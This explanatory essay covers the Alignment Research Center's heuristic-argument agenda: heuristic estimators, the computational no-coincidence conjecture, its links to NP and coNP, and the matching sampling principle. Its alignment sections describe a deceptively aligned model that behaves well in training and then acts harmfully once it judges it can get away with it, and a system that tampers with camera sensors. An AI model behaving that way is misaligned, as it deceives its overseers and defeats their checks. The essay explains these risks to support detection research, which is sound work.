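# What Settling the Heuristic-Argument Conjectures Would Give AI Alignment

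## What a heuristic argument is and what it is meant to do for alignment

A heuristic argument is mathematical reasoning that makes a claim plausible or gives an estimate, but is not a proof. Number theorists and physicists often use such arguments. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, wants to apply them to neural networks. It hopes to explain a trained network's behaviour in a formal language, then have an algorithm use the explanation to find and remove dangerous behaviour. The wider aim is AI alignment, which means building AI systems that try to do what their operators want.

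ARC's plan depends on two conjectures that nobody has proved in general. The first is that every surprising thing a computation does has an explanation short enough to use. The second is that estimates drawn from such explanations are at least as good as those from running the computation on random inputs. The programme goes back to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), in which Christiano, Neyman and Xu asked whether heuristic reasoning could be made as exact as logicians have made proof.

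### Twin primes

Their opening example, taken from the mathematician Terence Tao, is about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but a simple argument suggests there are. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number between 1 and N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The same is true of that number plus 2. Calculating how often both are prime is extremely hard, so we guess that the two events are independent and multiply their probabilities, which gives 1/(ln N)². This suggests there are about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs below N. That number grows without limit as N grows, so there should be infinitely many pairs.

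Christiano and colleagues call the guess in the twin prime argument the presumption of independence. The rest of the argument is ordinary deduction. If someone has estimates for the probabilities of A and B but knows nothing about how the two are related, they multiply the estimates to get the probability of both, and keep that result until they find a connection.

The estimate can be wrong by chance. Between 10,000 and 10,100, each candidate pair has about a 1 in 100 chance, so one should expect roughly one twin prime pair there, and finding none would not be very surprising. The same argument fails more seriously for neighbouring numbers, x and x + 1. It again predicts about N/(ln N)² prime pairs, and infinitely many of them with probability 1. But one of any two neighbours is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probability of 1 accounted for chance, but not for the possibility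 that someone would notice a connection between x being prime and x + 1 being prime.

A heuristic argument reflects only the connections that people have noticed so far, so a later argument can change its estimate. No later argument can undo a correct proof, because the proof excludes every unnoticed connection at once, which is also why proofs are so much harder to find. For the twin primes, the known corrections are mild and together raise the estimate by about 30%. The correction is much larger for the equation a³ + b³ = c³ in positive whole numbers. The simple heuristic predicts infinitely many solutions, thinly spread. But an algebraic identity turns any one solution into a larger one, and a careful analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, the estimated probability that any solution exists drops from 1 to 0.

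Heuristic arguments also differ from extrapolation from examples. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, a Harvard undergraduate thesis, separates inductive estimates, which assume that unseen cases resemble the seen ones, from deductive estimates, which work from the structure of the problem. Suppose a circuit takes 20 input bits and outputs a single bit, and that it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. An inductive estimate of how often it outputs 1 would be close to 100%. A deductive estimate that started at one half would count those 100 inputs as settled and leave the other million or so at one half, for a total of about 50.005%. ARC wants to know why a circuit would output 1 on the remaining inputs, and the 100 results don't show why, though the deductive estimate looks perverse here and Wu grants that inductive arguments are often more convincing.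 ARC later called deductive estimates "mechanistic".

### The heuristic estimator

Logicians made proof exact by specifying a language for proofs and a program that checks them. The program takes a statement and a purported proof, and answers "true", "false" or "don't know". Christiano and colleagues propose a counterpart, the heuristic estimator. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an algorithm G that takes a formally defined quantity X and a set of arguments π₁, π₂, …, and returns G(X | π₁, π₂, …), a best guess at X based on those arguments. G always returns a number, even when it is given no arguments. It accepts several arguments at once because any argument may need another to correct it. G does not look for arguments itself, so the quality of its estimates depends on the arguments it receives.

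Wu's illustration returns to the primes. Let X be the number of twin prime pairs below 1,000.

- With no arguments, G might return 500, having treated each candidate pair as a coin flip.
- π₁ supplies the prime number theorem, and the estimate falls to 1,000/(ln 1,000)², about 21.
- π₂ points out that if n is an odd prime then n + 2 is odd as well, and so twice as likely to be prime as a random number. The estimate doubles to about 42.
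- π₃ points out that if 3 does not divide n, it divides n + 2 half the time instead of a third of the time. The estimate comes down to about 31.

The true count is 35. If we continue the same way through 5, 7, 11 and the remaining primes, the estimate settles near 28, which is further off than 31, although every argument was sound. (An argument that smaller numbers are prime more often than numbers near 1,000 would raise it again.) Christiano and colleagues expect even an ideal estimator to become less accurate this way at times. A valid argument can move an estimate the wrong way by chance, and someone who selects arguments to mislead will usually succeed.

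No one has built G. The 2022 paper says that it should return constants unchanged, estimate a sum as the sum of its estimates of the terms, respect any proof among its arguments, ignore irrelevant or repeated arguments, and presume independence unless there is a reason not to. It reports no known algorithm with all of these properties. The 2024 paper adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, but finds computational barriers to achieving a version of that property in two test problems. In 2025, Wu still treats a universal G as an aspiration and studies narrower estimators for particular kinds of network.

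### A small circuit

Christiano and colleagues suggest practicing heuristic arguments on boolean circuits. Such a circuit takes bits as inputs and combines them two at a time through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. The task is to estimate how often the final gate outputs 1 when the circuit's inputs are random.

The crudest method is mean propagation. It assumes each input bit has a probability of 1/2 of being 1, then works through the gates in order, treating the two inputs of each gate as independent. In the paper's worked example, which has three input bits, the method gives 30/64, but the correct value is 2/8. The following six-gate circuit produces the same two values.

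| Gate | Definition | Mean propagation | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | z₁ OR z₂ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Q | z₂ OR z₃ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| S | z₁ XOR z₃ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| L | P AND S | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| R | Q AND S | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Output | L XOR R | 30/64 | 2/8 |

The method gives the correct probability for every gate except the last. There it multiplies 3/8 by 5/8 to get the probability that L is 1 and R is 0, adds the same amount for the opposite case, and gets 30/64, or about 0.47. The output is actually 1 for only two of the eight possible inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The estimate is wrong because it treats L and R as independent, when both depend on S.

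Suppose we now give G an argument showing that L and R share the input S. Half the time S is 0, so L, R and the output are all 0. The other half of the time S is 1, and the output is 1 when exactly one of P and Q is 1. If G still treats P and Q as independent, the probability of that is 2 × 3/4 × 1/4, or 3/8. The new estimate is half of this, 3/16 or about 0.19, which is much closer but now too low. A further argument corrects the remaining error by using the facts that P and Q share z₂ and that exactly one of z₁ and z₃ is 1 whenever S is 1. In those cases, if z₂ is 1, both P and Q are 1 and the output is 0; if z₂ is 0, exactly one of P and Q is 1 and the output is 1. The output is therefore 1 in half of the cases where S is 1, which makes the estimate exactly 1/4.

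One could try all the inputs when there are only eight, but not with a large network. Random sampling also fails badly on rare events. Christiano and colleagues note that it would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples to tell a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹². A structural argument can sometimes distinguish them in a tiny fraction of the time. They try cumulant propagation as a general method for tracking correlations between gates, but it sometimes returns impossible values such as negative probabilities, and they judge it inadequate as a universal estimator.

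### A diamond in a vault

ARC's standard illustration of the alignment problem is an AI system that operates the defences of a vault with a diamond in it. The system uses a model to predict what the vault's cameras will show after each course of action, and picks actions for which the predicted footage shows the diamond safely in place. But the footage could look the same if someone had taken the diamond and stuck a photograph of it in front of the lens, which ARC calls sensor tampering. People who judge by the footage would rate this outcome as highly as one in which the diamond is safe, and a training process that relies on their judgement would reward both equally.

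A model that predicts the footage accurately presumably must represent the photograph somewhere internally. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of extracting that information. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (Hilton, 2024) describes it as training an AI system to report its own beliefs honestly rather than what a human would think. The two reports agree whenever the human is right, so rewarding correct answers in those cases does not distinguish honest reports from the other kind. ARC's first technical report, which LessWrong's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* page dates to December 2021, was about ELK.

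Another danger is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other aim, then behaves badly once it judges that it can. In 2023, Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, gave the podcast host Daniel Filan the example of a system that keeps checking whether it could get away with murder. The answer is always no during training, but one day after deployment it is yes. No amount of good behaviour in training can rule out such a system, because it would behave well there anyway.

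Xu thought the two problems were more alike than people had assumed. In both, the measurable behaviour stays the same while the reason for it changes. The 2022 paper has a version of the diamond example that uses a face instead. A model may predict that a smiling person will appear on camera because a smiling person will be in the room, or because someone will tamper with the camera. An account of why the model makes this prediction might distinguish the two cases, even though the prediction is the same in both.

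### The intended route

Researchers already have two other ways of looking beyond measured behaviour. Interpretability research tries to make a network's workings intelligible to people, but it is unclear whether every network works in a way that people could follow. Formal verification requires proofs, and Christiano and colleagues doubt that proofs exist even for very simple properties of very small models. Formal heuristic arguments would be a third option. A machine can check them, as it can check proofs, but they may be uncertain, as interpretability findings are. One algorithm would find the arguments and another would use them, so people would not need to read them. Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes explanations written in mathematics rather than natural language, and Wu likewise says that no human needs to "understand"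 any part of the model.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a staff member's personal account of the current plan, describes a pipeline from training a network to aligning it. The pipeline's main steps are as follows.

1. Explanations exist. Whenever a network does something that a naive estimate would call very unlikely, there is a structural reason for it that one can state briefly. ARC has given this claim a precise form for one class of circuits, the computational no-coincidence conjecture.
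2. An algorithm can find the explanations, probably by monitoring training and recording each piece of structure as it enters the network's weights.
3. The explanations cope with real data. No formula gives the mix of questions that people put to a chatbot, so that part has to come from observation.
4. The explanations yield two tools. One estimates how often a model would produce a catastrophic output that is too rare to show up in tests. The other flags an input on which the model's usual behaviour arises for an unusual reason.
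5. Developers train the model against these tools until the estimated chance of catastrophe is acceptably small.

The route also needs a well-defined function to align AI to, one that scores outputs or states of the world as better or worse. According to the same account, this is the most neglected part of the agenda.

ARC's own staff acknowledge that some of the links are weaker than others. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the organisation in the summer of 2026, thinks it very likely that explanations exist. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives a less than even chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network. He also gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The tool for flagging unusual reasons is less developed. According to the staff account, nobody has yet stated the hope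 behind it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

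## The computational no-coincidence conjecture and what could settle it

ARC's reason for believing that explanations exist comes from ordinary mathematics. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has asked why his colleagues are so confident of some unproved statements, such as that every digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of π. His answer is a no-coincidence principle: whenever something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, the excess would need a reason, and mathematicians see no sign of one.

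The reason need not be a proof. The Alignment Research Center's 2025 post *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives the example of Chebyshev's bias. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians understand heuristically why this happens, but they can prove the bias only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

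This principle is hard to argue about because it is so informal. Neyman's thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) restates it for circuits, as the claim that if a circuit does something surprising, a short deductive argument explains it. This version still does not define "surprising", "short" or "explains". The computational no-coincidence conjecture makes the claim precise, but only for one property of one kind of circuit.

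### The statement

The conjecture is about reversible circuits. A gate is reversible if different inputs give different outputs, so one can recover the input from the output. A NOT gate is reversible, but an AND gate is not, because three of its four possible inputs give 0. A circuit made of reversible gates has as many output bits as input bits, and it permutes the possible bit strings.

ARC considers circuits on 3n bits. Call an input a hit if it ends in n zeros and the circuit's output for it also ends in n zeros. A circuit C has the property P(C) if it has no hits. The conjecture is that there is an algorithm V, the verifier, which reads a circuit C and an advice string π, runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of what it reads), and meets two conditions:

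- For every C with the property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

The same V has to work for every n. V does not have to find the advice, which serves as the explanation. An easy case is a row of 3n NOT gates, which turns any input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n ones. This circuit has no hits, and the advice can point to the gates on the last n bits.

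ARC suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates each. Every gate acts on three randomly chosen bits and applies one of the 8! = 40,320 reversible operations on three bits. The conjecture would be trivially true if circuits used only Toffoli gates, which are common reversible gates that flip their third bit if the first two are both 1. Every such circuit sends the all-zero string to itself, which is a hit, so none could have the property, and a verifier that rejected everything would satisfy the conjecture.

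V may accept some circuits that lack the property, and ARC gives an example in which it must. Suppose a circuit ignores its first n bits and acts on the other 2n with no visible structure. Only the 2ⁿ settings of the middle bits matter, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving a hit. We should therefore expect about one hit, and the chance of none is about 1/e, or 37%. Since V must accept every circuit that has the property, advice identifying the ignored bits ought to be enough for V to accept, even though many circuits that ignore those bits do have hits. Accepted advice is thus a heuristic argument that a circuit may have the property, not a proof that it does.

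ARC concedes that the conjecture is weaker than what it hopes for. The two conditions don't require π to describe the circuit's structure, so a verifier could meet them using advice that doesn't explain the circuit's behavior.

### How unlikely the property is

ARC estimates the chance of P by presuming independence. It treats a random reversible circuit as a truly random rearrangement of the 2³ⁿ bit strings. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, because the other 2n bits can take any value, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that ends in n zeros. If these events are independent, the chance of no hits at all is

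(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

The approximation holds because (1 − 1/m)^m is close to 1/e for large m. Here m is 2ⁿ and the exponent is m², so the result is approximately (1/e)^m.

When n = 10, the circuit has 30 bits. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, inputs that end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being a hit, so we should expect about 1,024 hits. The chance of none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. The true share of circuits with the property is much larger, because some have it for an obvious reason, as the row of NOT gates does. ARC infers that any circuit with the property has some special structure that explains it.

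A rare event does not always need an explanation, though. If 1,024 different things each have a 1% chance of happening, about ten of them will. Hilton, one of ARC's researchers, therefore intends the property to be so unlikely that we would not expect even one circuit, among all possible circuits, to have it by chance.

Whether circuits are likely to have the property by luck depends on n. At n = 10, ARC's recipe allows at most about 10^7,850 ways of building a circuit, so a great many could have the property by luck. At n = 20 there are at most about 10^69,600 ways, but each has only about a 10^−455,000 chance of having it by luck. Lucky circuits at small n don't threaten the conjecture, because V can try every input. For large n, a circuit that has the property by luck would be an outrageous coincidence. ARC's researchers have also generated small circuits with the property and found their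 structure obvious at a glance, but this is weak evidence about large ones.

### Two formulations that failed

ARC's first attempt used ordinary circuits with n input bits and one output bit. The coincidence was that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. This formulation had two flaws.

Ordinary gates lose information, so the differences between inputs tend to disappear in a deep circuit. Under some of the most natural ways of drawing circuits at random, most circuits compute a constant function, so it isn't surprising if one always outputs 1. The other flaw is that V could ignore the advice, run the circuit on a few random inputs, and accept if it output 1 every time. A circuit that always outputs 1 would pass, and one that behaved like a random function would soon fail, so the conjecture would be true for a reason unrelated to explanations.

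ARC then tried circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, where the coincidence is that the circuit never outputs all zeros. Running the circuit on random inputs no longer helps, because a circuit without this property may output all zeros on only about one input in 2ⁿ. At n = 100 that is one input in 10³⁰, so V could try a million inputs and still not tell the two kinds of circuit apart. But random circuits of this kind still tended to compute constant functions. Reversible gates solve that problem because they never map two different inputs to the same output.

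ARC is not attached to this wording and would revise it if someone found a clever sampling method that made this version trivial too. If the statement turns out to be true or false for an unsatisfying reason, ARC thinks true is more likely.

### The link to NP = coNP

A single hit shows that a circuit lacks the property, and anyone can check it by running the circuit. Nobody knows a general way to show just as briefly that a circuit has no hits. A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" has one. Whether P(C) holds is a coNP question. If NP = coNP, every coNP question would also have short certificates for "yes", but most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ.

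Deciding P(C) is also coNP-hard, which means that one can efficiently translate any coNP question into a question of this form. ARC shows this using an ordinary circuit C with n input bits and one output bit. C is satisfiable if some input makes it output 1, and whether a circuit is unsatisfiable is a standard coNP-hard question. From C, one constructs a reversible circuit C′ that acts on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z:

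- If C(x) = 1, C′ leaves all three blocks unchanged.
- If C(x) = 0, C′ flips every bit of z and leaves x and y unchanged.

C′ is reversible because running it twice restores the input. Suppose the input ends in n zeros, so that z is all zeros. If C(x) = 1, the output also ends in n zeros, and the input is a hit. If C(x) = 0, the output ends in n ones, and the input is not a hit. C′ therefore has a hit exactly when some x makes C output 1, so P(C′) holds exactly when C is unsatisfiable. ARC's footnote has "satisfiable" here, which must be a slip, because the construction gives "unsatisfiable" and coNP-hardness requires it.

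This is why ARC describes the conjecture as a much weaker version of NP = coNP. If V never accepted a circuit without the property, whatever the advice, then accepted advice would be a certificate that P(C) is true. Every coNP question can be translated into a question about P(C), so every coNP question would have such certificates, and NP would equal coNP. V's task is much easier if it can be wrong about up to 1% of random circuits, because it then only has to detect something that is unusual for a random circuit and might lead to the property, such as the idle bits above.

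V has to accept every circuit with the property, and the 99% condition covers all random circuits, including those with the property, so both conditions can hold only if fewer than 1% of random circuits have it. Hilton thinks it very likely that this share tends to zero as n grows. He says that otherwise the property would no longer be an outrageous coincidence and ARC would have to give up the conjecture.

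There is good evidence that he is right. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, cite a proof by Gay and colleagues that the outputs of a random reversible circuit are nearly independent. As long as each pair of outputs is close enough to independent, the number of hits has a mean of 2ⁿ and a variance of about 2ⁿ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of no hits is then at most the variance divided by the square of the mean, or about 2⁻ⁿ. This bound is far weaker than e^(−2ⁿ), but at n = 10 it is already about 0.1%.

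### What could settle it

If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, provided the property is as rare as it seems. Some V would then accept exactly the circuits that have the property, which make up less than 1% of random circuits. A refutation without further assumptions would therefore prove NP ≠ coNP, which implies P ≠ NP. Here P stands for the questions an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, not for ARC's property. De Bona (2025) draws this conclusion in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* and adds that a refutation should therefore be rather hard to find. It seems even harder than that suggests, since theorists have been trying to prove P ≠ NP for half a century.

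A proof may be out of reach too. ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, it is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, meaning that nobody can prove or disprove it from them. To prove that a particular verifier V works, one would have to show that no large circuit has the property by chance. The estimates above make such a circuit extremely implausible, but they assume statistical independence, as does the argument for infinitely many twin primes. ARC expects that no proof can rule such circuits out. It still thinks researchers could realistically find a specific verifier that would probably meet both conditions, even if nobody could ever prove that it did.

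Experts might come to believe in such a verifier without a proof, as they believe that there are infinitely many twin primes. They could invent circuits that have the property for new reasons and check whether V can accept them. For a simple verifier, they might prove the condition about random circuits by counting how many circuits contain any of the structures it recognises. ARC's doubts are about the other condition, that V can accept every circuit with the property.

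The remaining possibility is a refutation that depends on an unproved assumption. ARC's post does not discuss what such a refutation would look like, but the definitions rule out the most obvious approach, which is to describe an infinite family of circuits and prove that every one of them has the property. That proof, with a few details filled in for each circuit, could itself serve as the advice, and one could extend any verifier to accept it, so no single family of this kind can defeat every possible V.

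For the same reason, cryptography does not provide an easy counterexample. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that its code reveals nothing beyond its input-output behaviour. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explore obfuscating reversible circuits through small random changes that preserve what the circuit computes. Their method relies on a new assumption about how random long reversible circuits look even to someone who knows what they compute. Suppose someone applied such changes to the row of NOT gates until it was no longer visible. The advice could still list the changes in reverse order, and V could undo them and find the NOT gates. So short advice would exist, although someone without the list might never find it.

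A counterexample would have to be a circuit that has the property although nobody could knowingly construct it. One candidate is a circuit that flips every bit but can be turned into a plain row of NOT gates only through an exponentially long series of small changes. A conditional refutation would have to assume that such circuits exist and that no other polynomial-length advice could identify them. Cryptographers usually make the weaker assumption that no efficient algorithm can find a secret, which allows for a short hint that would reveal it.

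### Could the 99% be higher?

The 99% figure is somewhat arbitrary, and de Bona asks whether the conjecture implies a stricter version of itself. Let V be a verifier that meets the two conditions. A circuit is a false alarm if it lacks the property P but some advice makes V accept it. That advice and a hit together form a short certificate that the circuit is a false alarm, so whether a circuit C is not a false alarm is a coNP question. Any coNP question can be translated into a question about P, so an efficient algorithm f can turn C into another circuit f(C) that has the property exactly when C is not a false alarm.

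The stricter verifier accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C), each with its own advice. Every circuit with the property still passes. A false alarm C passes only if f(C), which also lacks the property, is a false alarm too.

The second check may not catch most false alarms, even though at least 99% of circuits without the property are not false alarms. f(C) is not a random circuit, so that figure need not apply to it, and the translation could carry over the same misleading structure every time. De Bona therefore assumes Reduction-Regularity: one can always choose the translation so that at least a fixed share δ of the false alarms become circuits that the verifier rejects. Each round then removes at least that share of the remaining false alarms. If δ were 10%, 22 rounds would reduce them from 1% of circuits without the property to under 0.1%. With enough rounds, one can raise the 99%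 to any figure short of 100%.

De Bona finds the assumption quite reasonable, while Hilton does not see why it ought to be true. The result also allows the running time and the length of the advice to grow exponentially in 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated share of false alarms. Hilton finds the stricter conjecture plausible if that much growth is allowed, so he would not lose much confidence in the original even if de Bona proved the result without the assumption.

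If the procedure needed much less computation, with the amount growing only in proportion to the logarithm of 1/ε, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. As another reply to de Bona points out, there are only exponentially many circuits of a given size. It would therefore be possible to make ε so small that the number of false alarms was below one, and so zero, which means V would never make a mistake.

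### A version for neural networks

Reversible circuits may differ from neural networks in exactly the ways that matter. Aaronson explains in *Theory and AI Alignment*, the write-up of his October 2025 talk, that Christiano originally chose reversible circuits because random neural networks are hard to work with. In many designs, a random network computes a nearly constant function, a problem ARC also had with ordinary circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson worked out which designs avoid this.

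Each neuron in a network takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and applies a fixed function σ to it, the activation function. Dunbar and Aaronson draw the weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and scale them so that the signals neither grow nor shrink from layer to layer. They then follow the correlation k between the network's responses to two different inputs. In a very wide network, each layer turns k into

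f(k) = (a₀² + a₁²k + 2a₂²k² + 6a₃²k³ + …) / E[σ(z)²],

where z is a standard normal variable, E is the average over z, and the a's are the coefficients of σ when one writes it as a sum of Hermite polynomials (1, z, z² − 1 and so on). Applying f layer after layer drives k towards a fixed value. That value can be 0 only if f(0) = 0, which requires a₀ = 0, and a₀ is the average of σ(z). Their theorem is that the outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when σ is nonlinear and this average is zero. A linear σ without a constant term also has an average of zero, but it leaves k as it was.

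The function tanh passes this test. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, fails it. Two inputs that start uncorrelated have a correlation of about 0.32 after one ReLU layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and the correlation keeps rising towards 1. Subtracting 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, from ReLU gives it an average of zero. A correlation of 0.5 then falls to about 0.43 and 0.36 over the next two layers, and continues falling towards 0.

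The theorem relies on an approximation from earlier work on wide networks, and the width may have to grow exponentially with the depth. For networks of polynomial size, it leaves a dependence between outputs that is only polynomially small, whereas for reversible circuits of polynomial size the dependence is exponentially small. In the network version of the conjecture, a hit is an input for which all n outputs are negative. This has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, far smaller than the error the theorem allows, so the theorem alone does not establish that networks without hits are rare.

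Dunbar and Aaronson propose a conjecture for tanh networks whose depth grows like log n. The property is that no input of 1s and −1s is a hit, and the conditions on V are the same as before. In the paper, the network has n inputs and n outputs, which also looks like a slip. Each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs would then have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of being a hit, so the expected number of hits would be one, and about 37% of random networks would have the property. No V could accept all of those and still reject 99% of random networks. In his talk, Aaronson uses 2n input bits and n outputs, which brings the expected number of hits back to 2ⁿ.

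Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether this version is true. In the talk, Aaronson is sceptical. He suspects that when a network does have the property, it may by default have it for some totally inscrutable reason. De Bona is also inclined to think ARC's conjecture is false.

Nobody appears to have since published a proof, a refutation, or a verifier that makes the conjecture trivial. Informal notes by awestover describe one attempt to refute it using logical formulas made up of many random constraints. Such formulas are typically unsatisfiable, and proofs of this are usually exponentially long, at least for the kinds of proof that researchers have studied. But unsatisfiability is normal for these formulas, so the lack of a short proof leaves no coincidence unexplained, and the notes end without a refutation.

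## The matching sampling principle and the results on random networks

A verifier for the computational no-coincidence conjecture would only accept or reject circuits. ARC also needs numbers, such as the probability that a model will do something catastrophic. ARC had worked on estimating such quantities for years, but had no standard for when a method was good enough. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets one. Given the same amount of compute, an estimate based on the structure of a computation should be at least as accurate as one from running it on random inputs. Researchers can check by experiment or by proof whether a method meets this standard.

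The standard also fits a simple alignment scheme. Developers build a catastrophe detector C, which labels each output of a model M as catastrophic (1) or not (0). They then search for a distribution D of inputs that makes the average of C(M(x)) as high as possible, while training M to make it as low as possible. A model cleverer than C might fool it, and ARC hopes to handle that separately by flagging outputs that look harmless for an unusual reason. Developers must also estimate the average throughout training, and random sampling is far too slow for this if catastrophes are rare.

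Knowing the structure can make this much faster. Suppose C flags an output only when three conditions all hold, and an analysis of M, C and D shows the conditions are independent. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of holding, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them would take only about 3 million.

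### The principle

Let M_θ be a network with parameters θ that turns a string of bits x into a number. In ARC's first version, the matching sampling principle claims that every architecture M has an estimator G_M, and every θ has an explanation π at most a constant multiple of the length of θ. For every error tolerance ε, G_M must then meet three conditions:

- It takes no longer than running the network on 1/ε² inputs, up to a constant factor.
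- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of M_θ(x), which is the average squared error of sampling with 1/ε² inputs.
- It is mechanistic.

ARC's reason for believing this resembles its reason for the no-coincidence conjecture. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits, and mean propagation predicts that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Running the circuit on about 10,000 random inputs would reveal the difference. Over 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, a gap of one percentage point is far too large to be luck, so something about the circuit must explain it. For example, several gates may share an input. π can include this fact, and G_M can use it to correct its estimate without running the circuit.

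Alternatively, the circuit may ignore all but its first 10 bits. Those have only 1,024 settings, and 49% of them could easily give a 1 by chance. The 49% then needs no explanation, so π only has to point out the ignored bits, and G_M can try all 1,024 settings. If it has time for only 512, it counts the other 512 outputs as half ones and half zeros. For random outputs, its average squared error would be 1/8,192, compared with 1/2,048 for sampling.

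That fourfold gain is modest, and it shows why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. When most of what remains is unstructured, no method can do much better than checking cases. Trained networks have a great deal of structure, so ARC hopes that an estimator that always does at least as well as sampling will do much better on them, though the principle does not guarantee it.

### When the explanation contains the answer

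The first version has an obvious flaw. π could simply state the average output, and G_M could copy it. ARC's repair is to give the network a second input c, the context, and to ask for the average over x for a randomly chosen c. The error condition becomes

E_c[(G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

The explanation π may depend on θ but not on c. If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible contexts, too many for π to list the answers, so it has to contain information that helps with most of them. ARC requires accuracy only on average over c because c might encode an arbitrary computer program, and no estimator could be accurate on the worst program without advice about it.

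G_M does not have to check that π is true, whereas the verifier V in the no-coincidence conjecture must reject all advice for 99% of random circuits. ARC considers a training process that tries many random settings of θ and keeps the one with the most extreme average output. That average is extreme only because of the search, so π can include the claim that θ is unusual but not a structural reason that G_M could confirm. ARC could require checkable explanations if it let G_M run |θ| times as long, where |θ| is the size of the parameters, but it does not expect that much computation to be practical. A further version of the principle, "train and explain", also requires an algorithm that finds π during training.

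The claim is very broad. If M is a universal computer with a time limit, a single G would have to estimate the average output of any program, given an explanation of that program. The claim also implies that one could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of each network's strategy.

### What "mechanistic" means

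ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose π suggests only that a circuit with n input bits has an average output of 0, and G then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. As with the 20-bit circuit in Wu's thesis, G is allowed to count only the inputs it has run, so it returns 100/2ⁿ, whereas a sampling method would return 1. If the circuit always outputs 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, but G is not allowed to return 1 until it receives that explanation.

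The Alignment Research Center's staff account gives the example of estimating the average of the Liouville function λ(i) over the whole numbers from 1 to 2³⁰, or about a billion. λ(i) is 1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. Among the numbers from 1 to 20, eight have an even number and twelve have an odd number, so the values add up to −4. Someone who treated these 20 as typical would estimate the average at −4/20, or −0.2. The mechanistic estimate starts at 0, on the presumption that 1 and −1 are equally common and that no value gives information about any other. The 20 known values then move it only to −4/2³⁰, about −0.000000004.

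One could also choose the 20 numbers at random. The estimate would still be mechanistic, because the rule restricts only what one concludes about the unchecked numbers. It could be badly wrong, since nobody has proved that the values are independent. ARC claims that if they are not, there is an argument that would correct the estimate.

The rule also applies to the parts of a network. If two neurons' activations rise and fall together on 100 inputs, a mechanistic estimator is not allowed to extrapolate that pattern to other inputs. ARC is this strict because a deceptively aligned model would also behave well on every tested input.

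The principle can be neither fully proved nor refuted while "mechanistic" is undefined. Without that word, the principle would be trivially true, because random sampling already meets the conditions on time and error. To refute it, someone would have to show that on some architecture no mechanistic estimator can match sampling, which requires knowing which estimators count. A full proof requires the same knowledge. Researchers can instead take one kind of computation at a time, exhibit an algorithm, prove that it is fast and accurate enough, and leave readers to judge whether it is mechanistic. ARC calls its statement a semi-formalization and thinks its own judgement of what counts as mechanistic is firm enough to guide research.

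### Random half-spaces

In the first case ARC solved, the task is to estimate the probability that a random direction in n-dimensional space lies in all of k random half-spaces. Each half-space is one side of a flat boundary through the origin. Presuming independence gives 2⁻ᵏ, but the true value depends on the angles between the boundaries.

Each half-space has a function that equals 1 inside it and 0 outside, so the product of all k functions is 1 only in the region common to all k half-spaces. ARC's algorithm starts with the constant 1 and multiplies in one function at a time. After each multiplication, it replaces the result with the low-degree polynomial that fits it best. It then computes the average of the final polynomial exactly. With more computing time, the algorithm can use higher-degree polynomials, and it matches sampling's performance as ε shrinks.

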